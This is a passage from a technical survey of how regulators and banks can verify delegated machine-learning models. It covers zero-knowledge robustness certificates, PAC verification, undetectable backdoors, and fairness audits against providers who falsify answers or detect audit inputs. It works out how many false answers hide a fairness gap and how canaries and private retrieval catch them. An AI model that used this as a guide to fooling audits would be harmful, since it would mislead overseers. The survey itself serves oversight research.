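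The other three schemes avoid this problem. One, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, makes the provider commit to the model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also put down a deposit, and a provider who can't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case, so there is no audit set to learn. OATH can fall back on real customers' queries. Even these schemes prove results only about the cases they check, and none comes with a bound like the one above for future applicants. The cryptography in all nine schemes may be sound, but their guarantees cover less than a regulator would want to know.

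Drawing at random from a public dataset after the provider commits doesn't solve the problem. The theorem still holds, but the "stream" is now the public dataset, so a pass shows only that the model does well on that dataset as a whole. The provider may have fitted the model to all of it.

The audit applications should also look like real ones. Scaramuzza and colleagues point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved differently during tests than in normal use. A committed model could do the same if the auditor's invented applicants are easy to recognise, for example because all their incomes are round numbers. The commitment prevents the provider from changing the model after seeing the applicants, but the provider could already have built in a rule for detecting them.

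Reusing an audit set is dangerous because step 2 reveals it to the provider, which can fit its next model to those applications or pass them to another company. A regulator that inspects 20 lenders a year with 10,000 applications each therefore needs 200,000 new ones every year. To measure accuracy, it also needs the outcomes, and a loan can take years to default. The regulator can use old loan files, though, if the provider has never seen them and the bank's applicants haven't changed much since.

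The auditor could instead keep the audit set hidden during the audit. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to one another. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that runs audits this way. In one of its examples, a group of banks jointly trains a model of creditworthiness. Arc uses commitments to check that the data, model and prediction under audit are the ones the parties originally used. It requires at least one of the computing parties to be honest.

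Hiding the set keeps it usable for longer, but every verdict still reveals a little about it to the provider. Multi-party computation also becomes very slow as more parties join. The remaining option is to replace the single inspection with continuous auditing on real customers' queries.

### Why privacy does not fit the protocol

The commit-sample-prove protocol needs a test that the auditor can run on a sample, with known chances of error. Differential privacy has no such test because it is a property of the training program, and no set of fresh loan applications can confirm it. Auditors can try to guess whether a given person's record was in the training data, but Luck and colleagues note that such tests often require a lot of computation.

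A provider can instead prove that it ran a privacy-preserving training program on committed data, as in Confidential-DPproof. But the provider chooses the data, and the privacy calculation relies on assumptions that the auditor can't check without seeing the data. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can exploit this to make privacy much worse than certified, without knowing anything about the auditor's data.

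One suggested repair is for each person to sign their own record and for the provider to prove that every record in the training data carries a valid signature from a different person. Nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently, or proved that it would stop more general manipulations of the data.

### Proving that small changes don't flip a decision

Sampling establishes a model's average behavior, but an applicant may want to know that a slightly different income figure wouldn't have changed the decision on their own application. A model is locally robust at an application x₀, with radius ε, if it gives the same decision for every application whose fields all lie within ε of those in x₀. There are too many such applications to test one by one, so the provider needs a mathematical argument that covers them all.

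*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a model's local robustness without revealing its weights. PANDA builds on CROWN, an algorithm that bounds the model's output between two linear formulas.

A small invented model shows how CROWN works. Let a be an applicant's scaled income and b their scaled debt, with a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. The model computes two intermediate values, a − b and a − 2b, replaces any negative value with zero, and subtracts the second from the first. It approves the applicant if the resulting score is positive. Here the score is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Now let each input vary by up to 0.1.

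1. The first value, a − b, stays between 0.3 and 0.7. It is always positive, so nothing happens to it.
2. The second value, z = a − 2b, lies between −0.3 and 0.3. After the replacement it never exceeds 0.5z + 0.15, the straight line that joins the two ends of the range.
3. The score is therefore at least (a − b) − 0.5(a − 2b) − 0.15, which simplifies to 0.5a − 0.15.
4. Since a is at least 0.9, the score is at least 0.3, and no permitted change can turn the approval into a refusal.

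Tracking only the lowest and highest possible values would have given 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which isn't enough to certify the approval. The linear formulas do better because they record that both intermediate values depend on the same income and debt.

In PANDA, the provider runs CROWN privately and proves only that the resulting bounds are correct, which takes less work than proving the whole search that found them. The hard part is proving that a straight line stays above or below a curve over a whole interval. For the S-shaped curves that some neural networks use, Zhong and colleagues show that it is enough to check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

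The times below are for one certificate on one processor core. The first model classifies people by income, and the others recognise handwritten digits. The last two have up to 2.9 million parameters.

| Model | Proving time | Checking time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| 2 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 per hidden layer | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
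| 4 layers, 1,024 per hidden layer | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same with S-shaped (tanh) curves | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a certificate for the income model, but the proof was only 19 kilobytes and took 0.02 seconds to check. FairProof's proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and every attempt to certify even the smallest digit model in the comparison ran out of time or memory.

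PANDA's guarantee has some gaps. The timed version omits the zero-knowledge layer, so it doesn't keep the weights secret. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding the layer would multiply the proving time by a small constant. The proof also covers a calculation with rounded numbers, and they haven't proved that a certificate for this calculation holds for the original model. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, but this evidence is only empirical. They point to Azkaban, a system developed around the same time, which accounts for rounding errors rigorously but has slower and larger proofs.

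A provider could also present certificates only for the applications where they come out well. The auditor should therefore choose the applications, and only after the provider commits to the model. The auditor could even use the share of applications that receive a certificate as the test in commit-sample-prove. With 1,000 fresh applications, it could estimate the share of all applicants who can get a certificate to within about 6 percentage points. The proofs would take about 63 hours on one core for the 226-second model.

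*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, in which the model's owner and the data's owner run CROWN together without revealing their inputs to each other. It takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and the network connection. This also hides the application from the provider, but the guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol. SecureCROWN is therefore better suited to a bank that trusts its provider to do so and wants to protect its customers' data than to a regulator who suspects fraud.

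### Why certificates and undetectable backdoors can coexist

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient test can tell robust models in general from backdoored ones. CROWN's robustness certificates are consistent with this result because CROWN, although it never certifies a false claim, may fail to certify a true one.

If the radius is large enough to include the small change that flips the decision, CROWN issues no certificates for the backdoored model. It must then also refuse nearly all certificate requests for the robust model that the backdoored one imitates, because otherwise the auditor could tell the two apart by counting certificates.

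This argument applies to backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights. A backdoor based on digital signatures may be hidden only from someone who queries the model. CROWN works on the weights, so it might certify many decisions of the honest model and none of the backdoored one. The auditor, who never sees the weights, could then use the certificates to tell the two models apart, which no feasible number of queries would allow.

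Certificates could also protect the bank from an applicant who triggers a backdoor by asking for 20,013 instead of 20,000. The model would refuse the original application, so if the certificate's radius covers the change, the altered one cannot have a valid certificate. A bank that required a certificate before every automatic approval would stop this fraud even if it didn't know the model had a backdoor.

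The rule would also delay honest applicants close to the decision boundary, along with everyone whose robust decision CROWN fails to certify. The number delayed would depend heavily on the model. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, CROWN certified at least 93 out of at most 100 images for every digit model. It certified 54 out of 100 cases for a model that sorts medical queries by risk, 18 out of 100 for one that chooses actions for a lunar lander, and 3 out of 100 for one that distinguishes robots from people by their writing. At that last rate, the bank would have to review 97 of every 100 approvals by hand.

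## Checking that a delegated model is close to the best available

Suppose the loan model has passed commit-sample-prove, so the bank knows that it errs on at most 9% of applications. The model may still be a bad purchase. If most defaults result from illness or divorce, perhaps no model could do much better. But if income and debt predict default well, a competent provider might have reached 3%. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy, an offer the buyer can't judge without a benchmark.

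The bank could collect enough data to train a rival model for comparison, but then it wouldn't need the provider. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) asked whether an untrusted provider could prove to a client that its model is nearly the best possible, even if the client has much less data or only a kind that is easier to collect. They named this PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" definition of learning.

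### What "nearly the best" means

The two sides first agree on a class H of models to compare with, such as all decision trees with at most 50 leaves. Let L(h) be the error rate of a model h on the stream of real applications, and L(H) the lowest error rate that any model in the class can reach. A training program learns the class if, for any stream, any margin ε and any failure probability δ, it can take enough random examples with their correct answers and output a model h such that

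P( L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The model is "approximately correct" because of ε, and only "probably" so because of δ. Learning takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its models can produce every possible pattern of answers.

In PAC verification, the provider and the bank exchange messages, and the bank then either outputs a model h or rejects. Completeness means that if the provider is honest, the bank outputs a model satisfying L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that whatever a dishonest provider does, the bank outputs a model that violates this bound with probability at most δ.

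The bank can measure L(h) by sampling. If it knew that some model in the class made no mistakes, this would be enough. It would need on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large d is, while learning takes at least on the order of d/ε. Usually the bank doesn't know that such a model exists, so the provider also has to show that L(H) is high, meaning that no other model in the class does much better than h.

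### Proving that nothing better exists

For simple classes of models, the provider can prove that every model has at least a certain error rate by pointing to a few groups of applicants. Suppose the class contains the rules that approve everyone whose income reaches some cut-off, and that 10% of all applicants earn less than 30,000 and repay, while another 10% earn more than 40,000 and default. A cut-off of 30,000 or more refuses everyone in the first group, and a lower one approves everyone in the second. Every cut-off rule is therefore wrong about at least 10% of applicants, and the bank can check the two percentages with a modest sample.

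The best cut-off may have up to twice the error that this argument proves, so the guarantee weakens to L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε.

Now suppose the rule has a separate cut-off in each of d districts. The provider sends d pairs of groups, and estimating every percentage separately would take on the order of d examples. But the bank only needs to check whether the list as a whole is accurate, which it can do by counting how often sampled applicants fall into the same cell. If applicants are spread evenly over 10,000 cells, the first repeats appear after about a hundred draws, and too many repeats show that the spread is less even than claimed. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues use a test of this kind to verify this class of rules with about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

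### When the provider names the Fourier coefficients

A much broader class is the functions with few large Fourier coefficients, including small decision trees. Suppose an application x has n boxes, each ticked (+1) or empty (−1), and let f(x) be the correct decision, +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". Each set of boxes has a Fourier coefficient, which measures how well the product of the boxes' values predicts the decision. The coefficient is the average of this product times f(x) over all possible applications. Adding up all 2ⁿ products, each weighted by its coefficient, gives f(x), and the squares of the coefficients sum to 1.

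If the correct decision is to approve whenever at least two of the first three boxes a, b and c are ticked, then

f = ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc

Only four coefficients are non-zero, even if the form has 100 boxes and there are therefore about 10³⁰ coefficients. A bank that knew which four they were could estimate each one from random past decisions. If the provider named a useless fifth, the bank's estimate of it would be near zero and do no harm. Omissions are more serious because, without the coefficients of a and b, the remaining terms ½c − ½abc cancel on half of all applications, and the bank has no basis for deciding those.

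*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol that detects omissions. A coefficient is large if its size is at least γ. At most 1/γ² coefficients are large, because the squares of all the coefficients sum to 1.

1. The provider finds the large coefficients by looking up the correct decision on applications of its choice, and sends the bank a list of the corresponding sets of boxes.
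2. The bank randomly divides all 2ⁿ sets into groups, using enough groups that two large coefficients are unlikely to share one. The number of groups depends on γ but not on n.
3. For each group, the bank estimates the size of the largest coefficient without knowing which set it belongs to. It estimates the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers, which it can write as an average involving f at four related applications, and takes the fourth root.
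4. If these estimates don't match the list, the bank rejects. Otherwise it estimates the listed coefficients from random examples and builds the model from them.

Fourth powers work because small coefficients barely affect their sum. In a group with one coefficient of 0.5 and a hundred of 0.05, the fourth root of the summed fourth powers is 0.501, while the square root of the summed squares is 0.71.

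Step 3 requires the correct decisions on particular applications, but the bank has only random examples. It therefore takes one example whose answer it already knows, places it at a random position in a list of Q applications, builds the rest of the list around it, and asks the provider for all Q decisions. Each application looks uniformly random by itself, so the provider can't tell which answer the bank will check. A provider that falsifies one answer escapes detection with probability 1 − 1/Q. If it falsifies one answer in each of 5Q rounds, its chance of escaping every time is below 1%. In total, the bank needs on the order of Q² random examples.

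The original protocol by Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues hides known examples in the same way, but the number it needs grows with n, while the number the newer protocol needs depends only on γ. Both let the bank use random examples, which are easier to get than the data needed to learn the model. Under a standard assumption called learning parity with noise, nobody can feasibly learn this class from random examples alone.

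The conditions are restrictive, however. Every combination of ticked boxes must be equally likely, each application must have a single correct answer, and the provider must be able to get the answer for any application it invents. The last two might hold if the bank wants a model that imitates its senior underwriters, who can rule on any file. They don't hold for predicting defaults, because nobody can lend to an invented applicant to see whether they default.

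### How much data the bank saves

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, study rules that approve an applicant whose score falls in any of d intervals. The provider sends a summary of the applicant population, divided into about d/ε cells, which contains enough information to find a nearly optimal rule. The bank tests the summary on its own sample, which takes on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced this to √d/ε². With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the first protocol takes 180,000 examples and the second 40,000, compared with 4 million for learning a rule without the provider's help.

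Bun and colleagues also cover rules made of k separate rectangles, which combine several measurements, such as income and debt. Gur and colleagues cover rules that depend on only k of n yes/no fields when nobody knows in advance which k. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Class of models | Examples to learn | Examples to verify | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs in d districts | d | √d | Error up to twice the best |
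| Unions of d intervals | d/ε² | √d/ε² | None |
| Unions of k rectangles | k/ε² | k^(6/7) × a large power of 1/ε | Fixed number of measurements |
| Rules using k of n yes/no fields | k·2ᵏ·log(n)/ε² (known method) | 2ᵏ × a power of k/ε | All inputs equally likely |
| A random class of balanced rules | d | d | Bank must output a rule from the class |

In the third row, the power of 1/ε would probably cancel the saving at realistic sizes.

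Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues constructed the class in the last row to show that verification can require almost as many examples as learning. Each rule in the class refuses exactly half of all possible applications. If every applicant would repay, the best rule is the one that refuses the rarest kinds of application. The bank can't recognise that rule without learning which kinds are rare, and this takes about as many examples as learning the class.

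Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class, the bank needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples if the protocol must work for any stream of applications, even if the provider knows the stream perfectly. Suppose there are d kinds of applicant, and the class contains every pattern of decisions on them. The bank must distinguish a stream where each applicant's repayment is a coin toss, so every model errs half the time, from one where each kind leans slightly towards repaying or defaulting, which a good model exploits. A single applicant of each kind reveals nothing about the lean, so the bank learns something only when it sees the same kind twice, which first happens after about √d draws. With fewer examples, a dishonest provider could pass off a worthless model as the best available.

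### Certificates that any bank can check

Developers usually train neural networks without proof that the result is close to the best in its class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a weaker goal, in which the bank's model must be nearly as good as the average model produced by a specified training program.

In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) pursue a similar goal with a certificate that the provider publishes once and any bank can check on its own data. It works for programs that use data only through queries for averages, each answered to within τ. Gradient descent can take this form, with each step querying how the average error would change if the weights changed. When a program makes k queries and each depends on earlier answers, the best methods need about √k/τ² examples to answer them. The certificate lists all the answers, so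 anyone replaying the program knows all k queries in advance and can check every answer on a single sample of about log(k)/τ² examples.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 96,000 examples are enough to estimate a million fixed averages to within 0.01, with at most a 1% chance that any estimate is further off. The formula for answering the questions one after another gives about 10 million examples, ignoring constants. As in commit-sample-prove, the provider shouldn't see the bank's sample beforehand.

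These certificates reduce the data needed but not the computation. Replaying the program takes roughly as much computing power as running it, and the bank lacks that power. The provider also has to publish the model, which many would refuse to do.

### Providers with unlimited computing power

Most of these guarantees hold even if a dishonest provider has unlimited computing power. They depend on the randomness of the bank's sample and, in the Fourier protocol, on the bank's secret choice of where to hide the known example. The assumption that learning parity with noise is hard matters only for whether the bank could have found a good model without help.

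Ngo and Kim's certificates are secure even against a provider with unlimited computing power if the training program makes no random choices. If it does, for example by starting from random weights, the bank can't supply the random numbers because it isn't present when the provider writes the certificate. The program takes them from a hash of the certificate so far. A provider with unlimited computing power could try variants until the hash came out in its favour, so the proof covers only providers with limited power and treats the hash as a perfectly random function.

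### Why rare triggers survive

A backdoor that changes the decision on one application in a million raises the error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so an almost optimal model with such a backdoor still passes for practically any ε the bank could realistically test.

Even an honest competitor might be unable to warn the bank. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a contest between two provers, one of them honest, over which of two models is better. Suppose the bank has only random labelled examples, and the dishonest prover's model is wrong on a single rare input. The bank can't refute the claim that this model is perfect until one of those examples happens to be that input.

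The Fourier protocol gives the provider less opportunity to manipulate the model, because the bank builds the final model itself and never runs the provider's weights. A method for removing backdoors without finding them uses the same idea. Other researchers train models to prove each answer separately.

### How far this is from deep networks

The efficient protocols cover intervals, rectangles, rules that depend on only a few fields, functions with few large Fourier coefficients, and some shallow circuits. For the circuits, Gur and colleagues guarantee only that the error is at most some multiple of the best available error, and that multiple grows with the number of inputs.

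They also have a protocol for all circuits of reasonable size, which would include deep networks run on ordinary computers. It needs only about 1/ε labelled examples, fewer than Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, because it assumes that identical inputs always have the same correct answer. That assumption fails for loans, for example, because two borrowers with identical forms don't always both repay. The honest provider must also search through every possible circuit, which is far beyond any real computer.

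A network's VC dimension tends to grow with its number of weights. If the dimension d were 100 million and ε were 0.05, the √d/ε² bound would be about 4 million labelled loans, ignoring constants. Even an ideal protocol might therefore need more repayment records than most banks have.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, suspect that hand-designed protocols won't scale to real systems, so they train neural networks as provers and verifiers instead. They test this on a toy graph problem and on checking computer code. A trained verifier that does well on average may still be fooled on particular inputs, so a regulator couldn't rely on it as it could on a soundness theorem.

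A bank that buys a deep network can use the simpler results as a benchmark. If the provider proves that every district-by-district cut-off rule errs on at least 10% of applicants, and that the network errs on at most 7%, the bank knows the network's error rate is at least 3 percentage points lower than the best such rule's, but not whether a better network was possible.

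## Auditing a provider who controls the answers

Meta ran the Japanese regulators' Ad Library searches itself and deleted the scam adverts it found. Reuters described the results from internal documents, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers. Within a few months, Meta's staff found fewer than 100 scam adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

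A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company had also removed the adverts from its platforms. If so, the search results were true, but they no longer showed how common scam adverts were, because Meta had removed them specifically where regulators were looking. The provider of a loan model has an even easier option, which is to send the regulator false answers without changing the model.

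Suppose the regulator has only black-box access, and the provider neither commits to a model nor supplies proofs. The provider can also tell which applications belong to the audit. This is realistic because companies usually know about an audit in advance or can easily detect it, as Godinot and colleagues note.

### How few false answers hide a gap

Let d be the model's demographic parity gap on the audit set and ε the tolerance. Changing one answer in a group of 200 people moves that group's approval rate by 1/200. A single change therefore reduces the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. To pass, the provider must alter at least

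m = (d − ε) · n_min

answers, rounded up. With 400 applications split equally between two groups, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two false answers. If the gap is 7 percentage points and the tolerance 2, it takes ten.

Unequal groups make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the minority, the provider can hide the same 5-point excess with two false answers. Sending more applications raises the number of false answers the provider needs but not their share of the total. In an audit of 10,000 applications with equal groups, it needs 250 false answers, or 2.5%, the same share as ten in 400.

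Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show that when the provider controls the auditor's only source of answers, the auditor can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because a genuinely fairer model could have given exactly the same answers.

### Catching false answers with canaries

The regulator therefore needs some information that the provider doesn't control. A canary is an audit application for which the regulator already knows the model's real answer from another source. For example, a refused applicant might show the regulator the bank's letter. If the provider reports during the audit that its model approves this application, the regulator knows the report is false.

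Suppose the provider alters m of n answers and the regulator has placed k canaries among them. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary and so treats it like any other application. Each canary then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With ten false answers in 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, this comes to about 10%. To reach 95%, the regulator would need 149 canaries.

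The auditor is more likely to catch a false answer if it draws its canaries only from cases the provider would gain by falsifying. For a provider that wants to shrink the gap, these are refusals in the disadvantaged group and approvals in the other group. If both approval rates are near one half, such cases make up about half of the audit set. Drawing only from them doubles each canary's chance of catching a false answer, and five canaries then catch at least one about 18% of the time.

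Good canaries are hard to get. Godinot and colleagues suggest labelling them by crowdsourcing or by querying the provider's public service. For a loan model, crowd workers can say only what the decision should have been, so a mismatch might be an ordinary model error rather than manipulation. Querying the public service works if the provider doesn't also recognise the regulator there.

Outside records also rarely match the audit data exactly. A decision letter may give a name but no gender, for instance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore count mismatches instead of treating a single one as proof. Let p be the accuracy with which the auditor can predict an honest provider's audit answers from the outside records. An honest provider produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − p, while one that alters a fraction γ of its answers produces them at a rate of

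γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In their example, which infers gender from names, p is 94.2%, so an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. In their tests on census income data, 127 comparisons in an audit of 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to measure p from independent data, because a provider that supplied the figure could overstate the normal rate of mismatches to hide its false answers.

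### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues try to make cheating harder by hiding which answers the regulator will read. Their protocol, R²esPIR, uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it is.

1. The regulator and the provider agree on a candidate set C of N applications that resemble the bank's real ones. C is larger than the set the regulator intends to audit.
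2. The provider runs its model on all N applications, stores the answers in a table and sends the regulator a digest, a short value that fixes the table's contents.
3. The regulator picks n of the applications at random, adds a few canaries that are also in C, and privately retrieves the answers.
4. The regulator uses the digest to check that the answers came from the original table. It then computes the gap and checks the canaries.

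Suppose the regulator wants an answer from the table's third column. It sends the provider an encrypted 1 for that column and an encrypted 0 for every other column. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the provider can multiply each column by its number and add up the results. Every column except the third is multiplied by 0, so the sum is an encrypted copy of the third column, which the regulator decrypts. The provider can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, and so learns nothing about the regulator's choice, as long as a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard.

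The method protects the provider less well. Each reply contains a whole column, and a curious regulator could read all of it, although Godinot and colleagues say that the regulator learns only the answers in its audit set.

A 128-kilobyte table holds about a million yes/no answers, and retrieving one takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. An audit of 400 applications would therefore take less than half a second and about 3 megabytes of traffic, not counting the time to prepare the table. With an 8-gigabyte table, each retrieval takes 3.6 seconds. The provider doesn't have to change its model but must run it on every candidate. Running a neural network directly on encrypted applications would be far slower, because each layer would need its own encrypted multiplication.

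Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on detection for models trained on datasets about credit card default, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter. The regulator audits half of the candidate set, and the tolerance is half of the model's true gap. The table compares their protocol with an open audit of the same size, in which the provider sees the audit set. The regulator has 50 canaries in both audits.

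| Data and groups compared | True gap (points) | False answers, open audit | False answers, hidden audit | Detection, open | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, education | 4.4 | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 2.7 | 34 of 6,750 | 134 of 13,500 | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 0.9 | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
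| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 2% | 3% |

The detection rate is low for hate speech because the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the posts, so the provider needs to give very few false answers.

In the other rows, hiding the audit set raises detection by between a third and nearly 100%. This gain comes largely from how the audits are set up. In the open audit, the provider removes only the half of the gap that exceeds the tolerance. Godinot and colleagues assume that in the hidden audit it removes the whole gap, which takes twice the share of false answers.

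### How much harder does cheating become?

The assumption comes from their main theorem, which adds a safety margin to the earlier formula. A provider that can't see the audit set has to allow for a sample that happens to show a larger gap than the candidate set does. If it wants to fail with probability at most δ, it is enough to bring the gap on the candidate set down to ε − γ, where

γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

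To reach that target, the provider must give at least (d − ε + γ) · N_min false answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. In all seven rows of the table, γ is larger than the tolerance, so the target is below zero and the provider can do no more than remove the gap entirely.

However, the theorem describes a target that is sufficient for passing, and a less cautious provider may pass with fewer false answers. The regulator needs to know the minimum number of false answers required to pass.

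The same inequality gives an answer. Suppose that the gap on the candidate set is still above ε + γ after the provider's changes. It then passes only if the sample understates the gap by more than γ, which happens with probability at most δ. To have a better chance than δ, the provider must therefore alter at least

(d − ε − γ) · N_min

answers. The margin is now subtracted instead of added. With 400 queries from 2,000 candidates, equal groups and δ = 0.05, γ is about 0.21. For any model whose gap exceeds the tolerance by less than 21 points, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

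A normal approximation gives a more realistic estimate. If the approval rates are near one half, the standard deviation of the measured gap is

√( ¼ · (1/200 + 1/200) · (1 − 400/2,000) ) ≈ 0.045

The last factor is there because the regulator reads a fifth of the candidate set. Suppose the true gap is 15 points and the tolerance is 10. With no false answers, the model would pass about 13% of the time by chance. To pass 95% of the time, the provider must reduce the gap by about 12.4 points, to 7.4 points below the tolerance. This takes about 124 false answers in 2,000, compared with ten in 400 for an open audit. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the probability of detection is about 22%, compared with about 10% for the open audit.

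The number of false answers grows twelvefold, but detection depends on their share, which grows only from 2.5% to 6.2%. That share would reach only 6.6% even with unlimited candidates, because almost all of the increase comes from the allowance for an unlucky sample. This allowance shrinks as the audit becomes more precise, so if the regulator retrieves 10,000 answers from 50,000 candidates, the provider needs to falsify only 3.2%.

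A provider that accepts an even chance of passing needs no allowance. It can bring the gap down to the tolerance by giving 50 false answers in 2,000, and the canaries are then no more likely to catch it than in an open audit.

The same approximation lowers the detection rate on real data. For race in the COMPAS data, a provider needs about 94 false answers instead of 156 to pass 80% of the time, the target Godinot and colleagues used. An auditor with fifty canaries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, which is better than the 68% for an open audit but well short of 90%.

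Much of the remaining benefit doesn't require private retrieval. The provider could commit separately to each of its 2,000 answers, so that it couldn't change them once the regulator openly named the 400 it wanted to see. Private retrieval also prevents the provider from learning which applications were canaries, so the regulator can use them again.

Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking for the smaller group's answers first. After that, the provider could change only the larger group's answers, where each change moves the gap less. They warn that the order of the requests could give the provider useful information.

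### Comparing the answers with true outcomes

A regulator without canaries may still know how some applications should have turned out, for example from old loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who uses such labelled cases as the audit set. The provider passes if the gap in its answers is small enough and their disagreement with the labels is below a threshold τ. Too many errors suggest that the provider has falsified answers to look fair.

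This check is useless if the provider knows the dataset and the threshold, because the provider can then look for a set of answers that passes both tests. Such a set must exist, or even an honest provider with a fair model would fail the audit. The regulator therefore can't rely on a public benchmark.

If the labels are secret, the provider's best strategy is to start from its model's real answers and change as few as possible to appear fair. If the true outcomes show no gap between the groups, the check never catches the provider, because moving to the nearest fair answers doesn't take it further from the truth. Detection becomes more likely as the gap in the true outcomes grows relative to τ. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive an exact probability of detection, but they have to assume that every model within the threshold is equally likely, which a regulator can't check.

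In their experiments, providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points by applying standard methods for making models fairer to the audit answers alone. The researchers then set the threshold using the most accurate model they could train, and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples. In the task of detecting whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, large enough audits made it impossible to hide a gap. In the other tasks, including predicting employment from US census data, providers could still hide part of the gap in the largest audits.

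Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make similar numbers of errors and the regulator can set a tight threshold. Loan defaults are much harder to predict. Suppose honest models err in 15% of cases and the regulator tolerates 18%. In an audit of 400 applications, the ten false answers that hide a 5-point excess raise the error rate from 15% to at most 17.5%, so a typical dishonest provider would pass. A canary is stronger evidence because it tests what the model actually decided, regardless of how often the model is wrong.

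### When the provider changes the model afterwards

A provider can also answer every question truthfully, pass the audit and then deploy a different model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked what an audit can still guarantee in this case. They assume the new model must agree with the old one on every audited application, since the regulator could ask those questions again. They also assume the regulator knows which class of models the provider uses. An audit is ε-manipulation-proof if every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the regulator's estimate.

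An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Suppose one group has 200 equally likely kinds of application, and the model refuses everyone in the other group. The regulator checks 100 of the 200 at random and gets a good estimate of the gap. But if the class contains every pattern of decisions on the 200, the provider can afterwards change any of its decisions on the other 100, moving the gap by up to 50 points.

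The regulator does better when the class is simple. If the model approves everyone whose income reaches a cut-off between 1 and 1,000,000, the regulator can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. After 20 questions, only one cut-off fits all the answers, so the provider can't switch to another without contradicting itself.

Yan and Zhang describe a procedure for any finite class of models. At each step, it picks the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models have similar gaps. No procedure without random choices can guarantee the same result with fewer questions. However, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute even a good approximation to the number of questions it needs. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a faster randomised version, which may ask more questions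 and must train many models.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends this approach to more than two groups. Its auditor learns how the model treats the groups relative to one another without reconstructing the model, which helps protect the provider's trade secrets. One version also tolerates false answers, as long as each answer has a less than one-half probability of being false, regardless of what happened earlier in the audit. A provider that always lies about the same ten applications violates this condition.

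### Why flexible models defeat clever questions

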